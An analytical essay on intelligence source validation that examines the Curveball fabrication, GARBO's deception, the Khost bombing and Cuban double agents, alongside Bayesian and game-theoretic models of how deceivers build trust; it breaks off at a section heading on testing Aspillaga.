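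Curveball spoke Arabic and English, and the BND recorded what he said in German. American officers then translated the German into English. They worked for the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that handled human sources. The service distributed 95 reports based on his account, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, almost all of them between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA issued another five in 2000, after its analysts had met German officials.

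At the CIA, the main readers of Curveball's reports were biological-weapons analysts at WINPAC, the agency's centre for weapons intelligence. American assessments became more confident as the reports accumulated. In December 2000, US intelligence agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, WINPAC judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. A year later, the agencies wrote in the National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for policymakers, that Iraq "has" biological weapons and mobile plants to make them.

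Curveball affected other judgements too. According to the Los Angeles Times, he claimed no inside knowledge of chemical weapons, but an analyst told the Commission that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons rested on their confidence about biological weapons. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about an "eye-witness account" of the mobile plants, which he said other sources had corroborated.

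### Who was supposed to test him?

The Commission found that Defense HUMINT "did not even attempt" to determine whether Curveball was truthful. Defense HUMINT officials believed that validation was the analysts' job, and that if analysts found a report credible, the source was validated. They also argued that they could not have tested Curveball because they were not allowed to meet him.

The Commission rejected both arguments. Analysts can judge whether a story is coherent, technically possible and consistent with the access a source claims, but they usually can't find out whether the source had that access, why he is talking or whether someone else directs him. Collectors are responsible for those checks, and the CIA's clandestine service routinely attempted them even with sources it could not meet. The analysts were therefore vouching for Curveball even though no American collector had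 investigated his background.

Curveball's identity was the part of his story closest to the truth, since he had worked in an Iraqi government office connected with the sites he described. Yet in February 2003 the only American official who met him before the war was still warning that there were questions about whether he "was who he said he was". Even if investigators had confirmed his identity, they would have learned little about the trailers, because a real engineer could still have made up a story about germ factories.

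That official, a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA, ran the only direct test of Curveball's access. In May 2000 he met Curveball to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, as a survivor of the accident might have been. The test was sensible because a fabricator would have struggled to prepare for it, but the result was inconclusive.

After the invasion, WINPAC analysts in Iraq checked Curveball's access more thoroughly. His supervisors, friends and relatives said the office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret project began. The people he had named as its designers did not know who he was. His family said he had been abroad when the accident supposedly happened, and travel records later showed that he had been out of Iraq from July to December 1998. American officers could hardly have interviewed his supervisors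 in Baghdad while Saddam Hussein was in power. But Curveball had travelled under his own name, so a search for travel records might have exposed him earlier.

### A source the Americans could not question

When Defense HUMINT asked to question Curveball, the Germans replied that he disliked Americans and would refuse to speak to them. They had also said several times that a meeting was impossible because he spoke no English. The American specialist who met him found that he spoke excellent English. The specialist also noticed that Curveball seemed to have a terrible hangover, and worried that he was an alcoholic.

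A service may have good reasons to keep an ally away from its source. Curveball might have stopped talking, or the Americans might have exposed him and endangered the family he had left in Iraq. But the false statement about his English should have made the Americans doubt the other excuse. If the Germans would not allow a meeting, the Americans could ask them to put American questions to him and hand over his exact answers. The CIA asked for transcripts of his interviews on 24 January 2003, twelve days before Powell's speech. Three days later its station in Germany was still trying to get them.

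Officers who could not question Curveball could still check his reports for contradictions. In April 2002 a second foreign service, which also received the reports, told the CIA that it had found several inconsistencies and that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The service was still "inclined to believe" a significant part of what he said because his technical descriptions were so detailed.

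Margaret Henoch, a CIA officer responsible for relations with the Germans, noticed that Curveball had been more forthcoming, and his information had improved, while he needed help to settle in Germany. Once he had the right to stay, he became less helpful. An honest refugee might also lose interest in long interviews after getting what he needed, so the decline was fairly weak evidence of lying. The earlier improvement was more suspicious, because people seldom remember an event better as the months pass. Henoch thought he had probably had some access and had embellished what he knew.

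### A wall across the road

The strongest evidence against Curveball before the war came from comparing his story with satellite photographs. In 2001 the BND had him build a model and draw detailed sketches of a site where he claimed to have worked. Analysts identified it as Djerf al-Naddaf, an agricultural facility near Baghdad. His sketches showed trailers driving in and out of its buildings, but photographs showed a wall across the trailers' route. Two foreign services pointed this out that same year.

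Asking Curveball for a drawing had exposed a detail he had not prepared, much as such requests do in psychologists' experiments with unexpected questions. The wall appeared in photographs from May 1997, and he did not know about it, which suggested that he had not been there since.

American analysts "set that information aside", one of them told the Commission, because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his account. Information from 1998 also indicated that the Iraqis had broken part of the wall and rebuilt it. Most analysts concluded that the wall was temporary, and some suggested that Iraq had put it up to deceive American satellites.

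The deception theory made the wall almost useless as evidence. Suppose a wall would block the route at one in twenty sites described by an honest witness, and at half of those described by a man who had left years earlier. Finding a wall would then favour the second explanation by ten to one. But if Iraq put up sham walls at half its real weapons sites, a wall would contradict an honest witness's description about half the time, and the analysts would learn almost nothing from finding one. They needed a reason to believe that Iraq built sham walls that often, and its general reputation for deceit was not enough.

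On 9 February 2003, four days after Powell's speech and more than five weeks before the invasion, UN inspectors visited the site. They found that the wall was permanent and found nothing to support Curveball's account, but the CIA stood by him for another year.

Analysts treated the absence of the trailers in the same way. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker stated that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". The Commission remarked that the analysts seemed never to have considered that the trailers might not exist. Suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had deceived inspectors about its biological weapons until 1995. But analysts should have given some weight to the failed searches, as they should have to the polygraph tests that captured Iraqi officials later passed.

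### Why technical detail was persuasive

On 19 December 2002 an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to decide how far the agency could trust Curveball. Henoch and a WINPAC analyst argued heatedly. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case. The assistant's memorandum the next day gave five reasons for believing Curveball, none of which depended on knowing much about him.

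| Reason in the memorandum | Its weakness |
|---|---|
| His reports were detailed and technical | A trained engineer could invent technical details |
| Other intelligence confirmed facilities he described | He could know the buildings without knowing of any weapons work |
| UN inspectors had found Iraqi papers on "mobile fermentation" | They showed that Iraqis had discussed the idea |
| American contractors had confirmed his design: "it works" | The contractors had apparently only made drawings |
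| A second émigré had reported a mobile facility | He supplied a single report and withdrew it in October 2003 |

The fourth reason sounds like an experiment. Leitenberg (2006) investigated the contractors' work in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* and concluded that graphic artists at Battelle, a research company, had drawn trailers carrying the equipment that CIA staff and the contractor thought such a plant would need. Nobody seems to have built a model or produced even a harmless substitute for a germ agent, though Leitenberg says later information might correct his account. Even a working prototype would have shown only that Iraq could have built such trailers.

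Detail can be good evidence when a liar would find it hard to supply. Suppose a man who had worked on the trailers would describe a workable design 90 per cent of the time, and a refugee with no technical training would describe one 5 per cent of the time. A workable design would have a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of the story. But an engineer who had never seen such a trailer might describe one 60 per cent of the time, which reduces the ratio to 1.5. The analysts counted Curveball's expertise in his favour, although it would also have helped him lie.

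Curveball's story also fit what analysts already believed. Inspectors had learned of Iraq's main germ-weapons plant in 1995, the year he said the mobile project began. WINPAC analysts found it logical that Iraq would replace the exposed plant with trucks it could hide. The agencies had also badly underestimated Iraq's weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to repeat the mistake. The Commission considered it reasonable to suspect that Iraq still had such weapons, but thought the suspicion had hardened into a presumption over the years.

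Henoch countered that the supporting evidence showed at most that Curveball had been to the places he described, and that he could have found some of his information in published sources. The analyst questioned whether Henoch knew Curveball's reports well enough to judge them. The analyst knew whether the trailers were technically possible, but that was a separate question from whether Curveball had seen one, and Henoch knew how little anyone had done to find that out.

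### Three supporting witnesses

In the estimate, the agencies attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, with his hundred or so reports, they had three people who had supplied one report each:

- The second émigré claimed in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making biological weapons. When satellite photographs of the site showed none, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding them from the satellites.
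- A defector connected with the exiles of the Iraqi National Congress described mobile laboratories. The DIA had already warned that he was a fabricator.
- A fourth source described fermentation equipment on trucks and railway cars. The CIA later discovered that he was not the direct source of the information reported under his name.

If these three had been honest and independent, their agreement would have greatly strengthened the case, but the agencies had not established that they were either. The December memorandum also mentioned that, at a 2001 meeting, other countries' services had judged Curveball's core reporting reliable. At least one of those services was itself receiving reports from Curveball, so its approval did not independently confirm his story.

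### What did the CIA's leaders know?

Some CIA officers say they warned their superiors about Curveball before the war. Tyler Drumheller, who headed the agency's European division, said he asked a German intelligence representative over lunch in late September or early October 2002 whether the CIA could meet Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German replied, "You don't want to see him because he's crazy." The German added that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, but that German intelligence would deny this publicly to avoid embarrassment.

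George Tenet, then director of the CIA, disputed this in his memoir. As Prados recounts, Tenet wrote that the German later denied having called Curveball a fabricator and remembered saying only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even this milder version was a serious warning. Drumheller said he passed the conversation on but thought it "no big deal" at the time, because he assumed the agencies had other sources.

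Henoch said that she and Drumheller took their concerns to James Pavitt, the head of the CIA's clandestine service, soon after the December meeting. In her account, Pavitt told her that she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should. Pavitt did not recall the meeting but agreed that it was the analysts' decision. His position was much the same as Defense HUMINT's.

Drumheller said he went to McLaughlin after seeing a draft of Powell's speech and told him that Curveball might be a fabricator. He remembered McLaughlin saying, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin told the Commission that he remembered no such conversation. His calendar showed a meeting with Drumheller on 28 January, but he and a document from the time indicated that it was about something else. Henoch and Pavitt remembered Drumheller telling them about the exchange. Neither had been present, so they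 could confirm that he described it around that time, but not what McLaughlin had heard.

Tenet called Drumheller the night before the speech to ask for a contact number. Drumheller said he warned Tenet that the German reporting had problems, and that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet agreed that he called but denied that they discussed Curveball. He said he first heard of concerns about the source well after the main fighting in Iraq had ended.

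Documents from the time partly support the officers. On 27 January the CIA's station in Germany reported that the BND had not been able to verify Curveball's information and urged "the most serious consideration" before using it. In an email dated 3 February, Drumheller told McLaughlin's assistant that the Germans could not vouch for the information, so the warning reached McLaughlin's office in writing before Powell spoke. But Drumheller did not call Curveball a fabricator in the email, and the Commission noted that criticism of Curveball grew weaker when officers put it in writing or passed it upwards.

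The Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard at least some version of the doubts, but less sure that he knew their full extent. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about them, though he had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove unreliable claims from his speech.

The American specialist who had met Curveball read the draft and emailed his own warning on 4 February. According to *the dots never existed*, an article that cites the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, a CIA official replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say".

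That reply suggests that at least one official thought the source's honesty no longer mattered to the decision. It does not show that anyone ordered analysts to believe him, and the Commission found no evidence of political pressure on their judgements. However, the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* notes that the Commission did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence, and that it did find that analysts worked in an environment that discouraged scepticism about accepted views.

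### The trailers in Iraq

In April and May 2003 coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq. Officers showed Curveball photographs of them, and he said some of the parts resembled those in the mobile plants he had described. The CIA presented the trailers as probable germ-weapons plants and as evidence that Iraq had been hiding a biological programme.

Curveball's recognition of the parts was very weak evidence, because he had a strong reason to say he recognized them and the trailers' industrial equipment might well have included something like the tanks and pipes in his sketches. The officers should have asked him for distinguishing features before showing him the photographs.

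Engineers could also examine the trailers without his help. Leitenberg writes that a team sent by the DIA had concluded in a draft report that the trailers were for making hydrogen. The DIA had the draft on 27 May, the day before it published a joint paper with the CIA supporting the germ-weapons theory. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed that the trailers were almost certainly built only to make hydrogen.

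By the end of October 2003, the WINPAC analysts investigating in Iraq had concluded that Curveball's reporting was "all false", but other analysts and CIA managers still defended it. The CIA's inspector general found that managers wanted the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work and were still trying to arrange an interview with Curveball, while analysts disagreed. WINPAC analysts told the Commission that managers also worried about how backing down would look to the agency's leaders and to the administration. The Los Angeles Times reported that one analyst who argued that Curveball had lied was accused of "making waves" and had to leave the office.

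Tenet asked the Germans for access to Curveball in late November 2003. The head of the BND agreed in December, although several of his senior officers threatened to resign. When CIA interviewers questioned Curveball in March 2004, they asked why his description of Djerf al-Naddaf did not match the satellite photographs. He could not or would not explain. This was a known-answer question, and the CIA could have asked the Germans to put it to him in 2001.

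The CIA recalled Curveball's reports in May 2004. Valerie Plame Wilson, a former CIA officer whom Prados quotes, dates the official burn notice to June. The BND was still officially defending his reporting that September.

### Whom was he working for?

Because the Iraqi National Congress had supplied other false witnesses, some people suspected that it had coached Curveball. The Commission reported that CIA investigators found no evidence that it or any other organisation had directed him. As far as anyone has shown, he was a fabricator working for himself. Checking his employment and travel could expose such a man, but it might not expose a source sent by an adversary service, which could have chosen someone who really was in the right place in 1998.

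The CIA suspected that Curveball lied to get permanent asylum. When he first applied, officials essentially told him to wait his turn, and he then offered information about his work in Iraq. In February 2011 he admitted in a newspaper interview that he had invented the mobile factories, and said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. Both motives may have been real, but by 2011 he had a reason to prefer the political one because it made him look better. The timing of his reports also fits the asylum explanation well.

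### The burn notice that analysts missed

A fabricator's information can stay in use after he is caught, as happened with the defector connected with the Iraqi National Congress. The group's representatives in Washington introduced him to the DIA in February 2002. He passed a polygraph test, but the officer who questioned him suspected that someone had coached him. In May the DIA issued a burn notice, the kind of warning American agencies had devised fifty years earlier for paper mills.

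However, Defense HUMINT did not recall his report or attach the warning to it electronically. Analysts who found the report in their files had to remember the notice and recognise that it concerned this source. By July they were using his information again, and it went into the October estimate. The drafters cited a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted him as an unnamed defector.

Powell also cited him, as "an Iraqi major who defected". A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the burn notice attended two meetings, on 2 and 3 February 2003, to check the speech, but said nothing because he did not realise that the passage came from this man. The "drop memorandum" that American agencies failed to adopt in 1953 would have addressed this problem by listing every report from a discredited source.

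Britain had a comparable failure. In September 2002 the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) circulated two reports on Iraqi chemical and biological weapons from a new source whom it was still testing. According to the 2016 report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, questions soon arose about his description of glass containers for chemical agents, which resembled a scene in the film *The Rock*. By February 2003 SIS had concluded that he was lying, but did not formally withdraw the reports until July, after the invasion. It had brought the original intelligence directly to the prime minister's attention, but did not tell his office that the source had lied.

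## Can a record of true reports establish a source's good faith?

A fabricator such as Curveball has to invent his reports, so a long run of true ones is good evidence that a source is not a fabricator. It does not show that the source is loyal, though officers often conclude that it does. A true report is evidence of honesty rather than hostile control only if a controlled source would have been less likely than an honest one to give it.

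The source who correctly predicted that a general would lose his post could be honest, controlled or a fabricator. Honest and controlled sources would be right equally often about such events, and a fabricator a quarter as often. If the officer initially thinks all three equally likely, and the source makes ten correct predictions of this kind, each independent of the others, the chance that he is a fabricator falls to about one in two million. The chances that he is honest and that he is controlled each rise from a third to about a half. Another ninety correct predictions would leave them there, because each prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1 between honest and controlled sources.

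A very good record can even count against a source. Honest sources mishear things and repeat other people's mistakes, but a service that directs a source can check its own files before he reports. If an honest source would be right 80 per cent of the time and a controlled one 95 per cent, ten correct reports in a row are about 5.6 times as likely to come from the controlled source, since (0.95 / 0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 5.6. The investigators of Anton Turkul's wartime spy ring reasoned similarly when they decided that only the Soviets could have supplied such reliable reports. But an adversary who expects this reasoning can add a few mistakes, so an imperfect record doesn't clear a source either.

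### An enemy who can wait

An adversary who wants to mislead an opponent must let his agent lie at some point. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses when lying would benefit the adversary. In its model, a decision-maker depends on an informant without knowing whether he is a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The informant reports repeatedly, and some reports matter more than others. After acting on each report, the decision-maker finds out whether it was true.

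An enemy who lies gives himself away, so he lies only when a lie is worth at least as much to him as the reputation it destroys. Until then he tells the truth, as a friend would. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies this idea to politics, with spies as one of its examples, and describes partnerships that last until one partner exploits the trust he has built.

One round shows how much trust a true report should earn. Suppose the decision-maker thinks the informant equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and an enemy would lie in this round 40 per cent of the time. An enemy would then tell the truth 60 per cent of the time, and after a true report the probability that the informant is a friend is

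0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625

If an enemy would never lie this early, the calculation becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), and trust stays at 0.5. The report is true in both cases, but it raises trust only in the first, because there the informant passed up a chance to lie that an enemy might have taken.

How often an enemy lies early depends on what he expects to gain later. Suppose there are only two rounds. In each, the decision-maker has to prepare for one of two equally likely events, and he divides his effort between them according to how far he believes the report. His loss is the stake multiplied by the square of the share of effort he put in the wrong place. The enemy wants to maximize that loss.

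If the source is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and an enemy lies early 40 per cent of the time, the decision-maker should give the first report a 0.8 probability of being true. He loses 0.64 of the early stake if the report is a lie and 0.04 if it is true, so an enemy gains 0.60 of that stake by lying at once. An enemy who tells the truth enters the second round with trust of 0.625, and his lie there causes a loss of 0.39 of the later stake. If he had already exposed himself, the decision-maker would ignore him and divide his effort evenly, losing 0.25 of that stake. The enemy therefore gains 0.14 of the later stake by waiting. The two gains are equal when the later stake is about 4.3 times the early one, and only then would an enemy be willing to lie sometimes and wait at other times.

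The same calculation for other stakes gives these results:

| Later stake compared with the early one | How often an enemy lies early | Trust after a true early report |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 68% | 76% |
| 4.3 times as large | 40% | 62.5% |
| 20 times as large | 15% | 54% |
| 100 times as large | 4% | 51% |

An enemy's early reports reveal less about him the more he stands to gain from a later deception and the more the decision-maker already trusts him. If the decision-maker is initially 80 per cent sure that the informant is a friend, an enemy will always tell the truth in the first round as long as the later stake is at least 2.6 times the early one. A true first report then leaves trust at 80 per cent. A source whom everyone already believes may supply true reports for years without giving any further evidence of his loyalty.

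### Twenty rounds in a laboratory

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, had people play a twenty-round version of this game in which the fifth round counted five or ten times as much as any other. In the basic version, one sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people, who earned more the more wrong the receiver was. About a quarter of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, and they earned more than those who used other strategies. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie took no special care in the fifth round.

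The receivers' mistake was understandable. The experimenters had told them that human senders lied about half the time. A receiver who assumed that this rate applied in every round would expect only one person in sixteen to tell the truth four times running. Four true messages would therefore raise his estimate of the chance that he was dealing with the honest computer from 20 per cent to 80. But if all the human senders waited until the fifth round to lie, the correct figure would still be 20 per cent. Ettinger and Jehiel could account for the results by assuming that three-quarters of the players reasoned in this coarse way.

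An intelligence officer would make the same error if he learned from old cases that enemy agents lie in a third of their reports and applied that figure to an agent's first year, because nearly all the lies may come later.

Waiting a fixed time before trusting a source doesn't establish his good faith. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, model a spy who may have secretly gained the ability to read a target's messages. Each time the spy does nothing unusual, the target becomes less suspicious and communicates more openly, which makes the ability more tempting to use. The spy uses it at an unpredictable moment, so a quiet period never proves that nobody is listening. If a service relaxed its checks on every source after five years, an adversary who knew the rule would tell his agents to behave for five years.

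Sobel's model leaves out several things that matter in espionage. His informants differ only in their loyalty, but an honest source can also be incompetent. *The Confidence Game*, a 2026 paper on delegating work to AI systems, treats honesty and ability separately for this reason. The decision-maker in the model also discovers every lie, which intelligence services do not. And an enemy agent may never need to lie about anything except whom he serves, because he can learn a lot just by working for the other side. Begoum lists its intelligence needs, training methods, equipment and officers' identities.

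### GARBO

Chickenfeed is true information that a service can lose without serious harm and gives away to make its controlled source credible. The opponent may already have it, it may concern a weapon the army is about to retire, or it may arrive too late to use. According to Begoum, services often pass this material first so that the opponent will accept the later deception more readily. He adds that a service sometimes keeps running an agent it knows the enemy has turned, partly to see what material the enemy is willing to release and how senior the people releasing it are.

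The best-known agent to benefit from chickenfeed was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 code-named GARBO. He began as a fabricator. After British officials in Madrid turned him away in 1941, he offered to spy for the Abwehr, German military intelligence, and said he was going to England. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote his reports there. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised Britain's double agents, wrote in *The Double-Cross System* (1972) that Pujol had little more than a guidebook, a map and an old railway timetable to work from.

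Pujol made mistakes that a few known-answer questions would have exposed. He told the Germans that some men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine. They believed him anyway, and Masterman records that they prepared to attack an invented convoy from Liverpool to Malta. This helped persuade the British that he would be more useful on their side, and in April 1942 they brought him to England.

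Once MI5 controlled him, GARBO no longer had to guess. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of 27 sub-agents, and the armed services released true information for them to report. According to Harris's summary of the case in the MI5 files, GARBO wrote letters with accurate details of the preparations for the November 1942 Allied landings in North Africa. MI5 arranged for the letters to carry postmarks from before the landings but reach the Germans afterwards. The Germans praised the letters and regretted the delay.

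Those letters were very weak evidence of GARBO's loyalty. They arrived too late to harm the Allies, so a British-controlled agent would have been just as willing to send them. A German officer could still reasonably have concluded that GARBO had good access, since he had evidently learned about a major secret operation in advance and the slow wartime post explained why his news was late.

MI5 used the same method on a larger scale in June 1944. Allied headquarters allowed GARBO to send a warning of the Normandy invasion a few hours before the troops landed, too late for the Germans to move significant forces. The German radio operators in Madrid were not listening at the agreed time and received the message only after the landings had begun. GARBO could then complain that they had wasted his most important report.

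Shortly after midnight on 9 June he sent the message that all this had prepared for. Over about two hours, he told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion to draw away their reserves, and that a second Allied army in south-east England would probably attack near Calais. That army did not exist. The message reached Hitler's headquarters, and German commanders kept strong forces around Calais for weeks.

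It is hard to say how much of this was due to GARBO's record. The Germans already thought Calais was the likely target, and the Allies were supporting the story with false radio traffic and dummy landing craft. Heuer argues that deceptions which reinforce what an opponent believes seldom fail, so a less trusted agent might also have succeeded. Other German agents in Britain seemed to support GARBO, but MI5 controlled them as well.

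No army landed at Calais, and in Sobel's model the discovery of that lie would have ended GARBO's credibility. Instead, the Germans told him at the end of July that he had been awarded the Iron Cross. He had never guaranteed the second attack, and the British gave the plausible explanation that Normandy had gone so well that the Allies had sent troops there instead. A false statement about someone's intentions is useful to a deceiver partly because events can seldom refute it.

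Heuer suggests another reason why trust can outlast the evidence for it. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Many still believed they were good or bad at the task after the experimenters explained that the scores were meaningless. Heuer also recounts a case from Masterman in which the British tried to discredit one of their double agents, hoping to make the others look better. The Germans would not believe that the agent had changed sides, however obviously he misbehaved.

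### Khost

While GARBO used his reputation to make the Germans believe a story, Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, used his to get close to the people who trusted him. He had written for extremist websites under a false name, and Jordanian intelligence arrested him in January 2009. He agreed to work for the Jordanians, who were cooperating with the CIA, and that spring went to the tribal areas of Pakistan to look for al-Qaeda's leaders.

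His results, as Joby Warrick describes them in *The Triple Agent* (2011), were remarkable. His accounts of the effects of American drone strikes agreed with what the CIA could see for itself. He sent a video clip of himself with Atiyah Abd al-Rahman, a senior al-Qaeda figure. In November he reported that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, and gave medical details that matched information the CIA already held.

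The medical details were in effect a known-answer test, which al-Balawi passed because he really did have access to al-Qaeda. That access would be expected whether he had infiltrated the group or was working for it. The video had the same weakness. It showed that al-Qaeda's leaders accepted him, which his American readers took as the achievement of a brave spy, but a loyal member would have won that acceptance more easily. Together the reports made it very unlikely that he was inventing his contacts for money, but they gave almost no evidence of which side he was on.

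There were also reasons to doubt his loyalty from the start. He had recently been calling for violence against the United States, and he had agreed to change sides only after an arrest, which the CIA's 1960 guide had described as an unpromising beginning. A Jordanian officer told a CIA officer in Amman that al-Balawi might be working for al-Qaeda, but a CIA review later found that the warning had not reached the people preparing to meet him.

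No CIA officer had met al-Balawi before 30 December 2009, when he arrived at the agency's base in Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. The guards let his car through without searching him, and more than a dozen people were waiting to greet him. He set off a bomb under his clothes and killed seven CIA employees, a Jordanian intelligence officer and an Afghan driver.

If he was leading the Americans to Zawahiri, his information was more valuable than almost anything the CIA had received in years. That was a reason to meet him, but it also made the meeting the obvious time for an enemy posing as a source to attack. A search at the gate would have protected the officers without their having to decide whether he was loyal. An honest source might have resented the search, but that would have done much less harm than trusting an enemy.

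### The cost of telling the truth

Officers who rely on a source's record can rightly reply that a true report is evidence of good faith if it badly damages the adversary, because a controlled source is less likely to deliver such a report. The likelihood ratio is 1 only for truths that an adversary would give away freely.

Suppose a source names a spy inside the officer's own foreign ministry, and investigators confirm the report. The officer thinks an honest source in this position would supply such a name half the time, while an adversary would sacrifice such a spy only one time in twenty. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.05, or 10. If the odds that the source is honest were even beforehand, the probability rises to 91 per cent, which is higher than a hundred accurate reports about trivial matters such as canteen prices could raise it.

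In *Nosenko*, Heuer (1987) calls this reasoning "cost accounting". It was the main argument of the CIA officers who believed Yuri Nosenko. Heuer thinks it led them to the right answer, but he warns that it depends on knowing how much an adversary is prepared to give up.

The officer has to know the cost to the adversary, which may be very different from the value of the report to himself. The spy in the foreign ministry might be about to retire. The adversary might have learned from another agent that investigators were already following him. If the spy was finished anyway, the adversary might name him half the time, and the ratio would fall to 1. Suppose the officer is 70 per cent sure that the spy was still valuable. The chance that a controlled source would name him is then

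0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185

and the ratio is 0.5 / 0.185, or about 2.7. The probability that the source is honest rises only to 73 per cent. The officer's service gains just as much from catching the spy, so officers who are pleased with a report are poorly placed to notice that it was cheap.

GARBO's D-Day warning also looked different to each side. A German might have found it inconceivable that the British would disclose their own invasion. The Allied commanders gave up very little by allowing a few hours' notice, and they had worked out beforehand how late the message must be. The Germans could have judged the sacrifice better by asking what they could have done with the warning if it had arrived on time than by considering how important its subject was.

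An adversary may also give up information that really is valuable. During the war, the Germans took control of radios belonging to the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and used them to send Moscow some accurate and important information so that it would keep trusting the network. In Heuer's view, cost accounting works in routine cases but can fail in rare cases with exceptional stakes, because some goal can always be important enough to justify the sacrifice. The two-round calculation above gives the same result. An officer who has seen only routine cases will also know roughly what adversaries usually give away, but not what they would give away to conceal an invasion.

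A sceptic cannot use this weakness to explain away every sacrifice. If he thinks that an adversary controls several sources, he has to add up what all of them have revealed, rather than answer each new loss by imagining a larger deception. Heuer describes a CIA counterintelligence officer who had accepted a theory that Moscow was running a vast deception through its defectors. He began to doubt it when he learned that a senior East European officer had been supplying important Warsaw Pact documents for many years. Moscow might have given up some spies to protect a better one, but it was much harder to see why it would also give up its alliance's military secrets.

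Harmless information, however, does not show that a source is controlled. A junior clerk may know nothing that would hurt his government. If 95 per cent of honest clerks and practically all controlled ones would supply nothing damaging in a year, a year of harmless reports has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, and the officer should hardly change his mind. Heuer concludes that cost accounting, or weighing this damage, can prove only the absence of deception, never its presence, which seems slightly too strong. Suppose the source is a general's aide who claims to read the war plans, and four out of five honest aides would have supplied something damaging within the year. If a controlled aide almost never would, a year without anything damaging is about five times as likely if he is controlled as if he is honest, though he may instead be timid or have exaggerated his access.

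An officer can better judge how much a true report would harm an adversary if he chooses the subject himself. When a source decides what to report, an adversary who directs him can pick truths that do it little harm. The case officer might ask the clerk in the transport ministry for next week's fuel deliveries to the missile base, which satellite photographs will confirm or contradict. An adversary would have to persuade its own armed forces to release the timetable, as MI5 had to persuade Britain's to release information for GARBO, and would have only a few days to do it. If an honest clerk could get the timetable 60 per cent of the time and a controlled one would bring it 20 per cent of the time, a correct answer is three times as likely to come from an honest clerk as from a controlled one. If he says that he couldn't get it, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8, or two to one against him. The officer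 will need several such requests, on unrelated matters that the adversary would want to protect, and must accept that some honest clerks cannot answer any of them.

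## How did Cuba and its allies control the CIA's agents for so long?

On 6 June 1987 Major Florentino Aspillaga Lombard, the chief of Cuban intelligence in Prague, drove an embassy car into Austria and introduced himself to American diplomats in Vienna. He was 40 and had worked for Cuban intelligence since his teens. According to *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War* and a companion column, published the following year by the newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta, he secretly told the CIA that nearly every agent it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was loyal to Fidel Castro.

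By then Castro had shown some of them publicly. On 6 July 1987 Cuban television began a six-part series called "The CIA War Against Cuba", with film of American diplomats picking up bags and marking benches in the woods outside Havana. On 24 July ten Cubans told reporters how they had fooled the CIA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim*, they displayed radios hidden in a briefcase and a picnic basket, and hollow fake rocks in which they said the agency had left them money.

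American officials dismissed the campaign as an attempt to endanger legitimate diplomats, divert attention from Cuba's domestic problems and counter the effect of a recent defection. They may have been right about the motives, but the double agents could still have been real. The ten Cubans gave three reasons for coming forward: the CIA had detected them, they wanted to expose its intrigues, and they might soon be in danger of exposure. In August Time offered the simpler explanation that Aspillaga was talking to the CIA and had already blown their cover.

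### How many there were

The usual count of double agents comes from Brian Latell, a retired CIA analyst who interviewed Aspillaga in 2007 and published *Castro's Secrets* in 2012. MercoPress' *Fidel Castro an unchallenged master-spy, admits veteran CIA analyst in a book* (2012) gives Latell's total as four dozen, while Coffey's review for the CIA's journal, also titled *Castro's Secrets* (2012), gives it as more than four dozen. Cuban television showed 27, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*.

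None of these accounts gives the total number of CIA agents in Cuba, so they cannot show that nearly all were false. Aspillaga couldn't have known that either, because he would not have heard of any agent Cuban intelligence had failed to detect. Only the CIA could compare his names with its own list, and Anderson and Van Atta's informants in the agency said he was right about most of its agents.

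The accounts also differ on when the agents began working for Castro. Coffey writes that Cuban intelligence discovered and turned the four dozen, and sent others to the CIA as dangles. But all ten Cubans at the press conference said they had worked for Cuban intelligence before they met the CIA. Anderson and Van Atta report both kinds of agent. An agent whom Cuba turned later could honestly have passed every test when the CIA recruited him, so testing him only then would not have helped.

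### Testing Aspillaga

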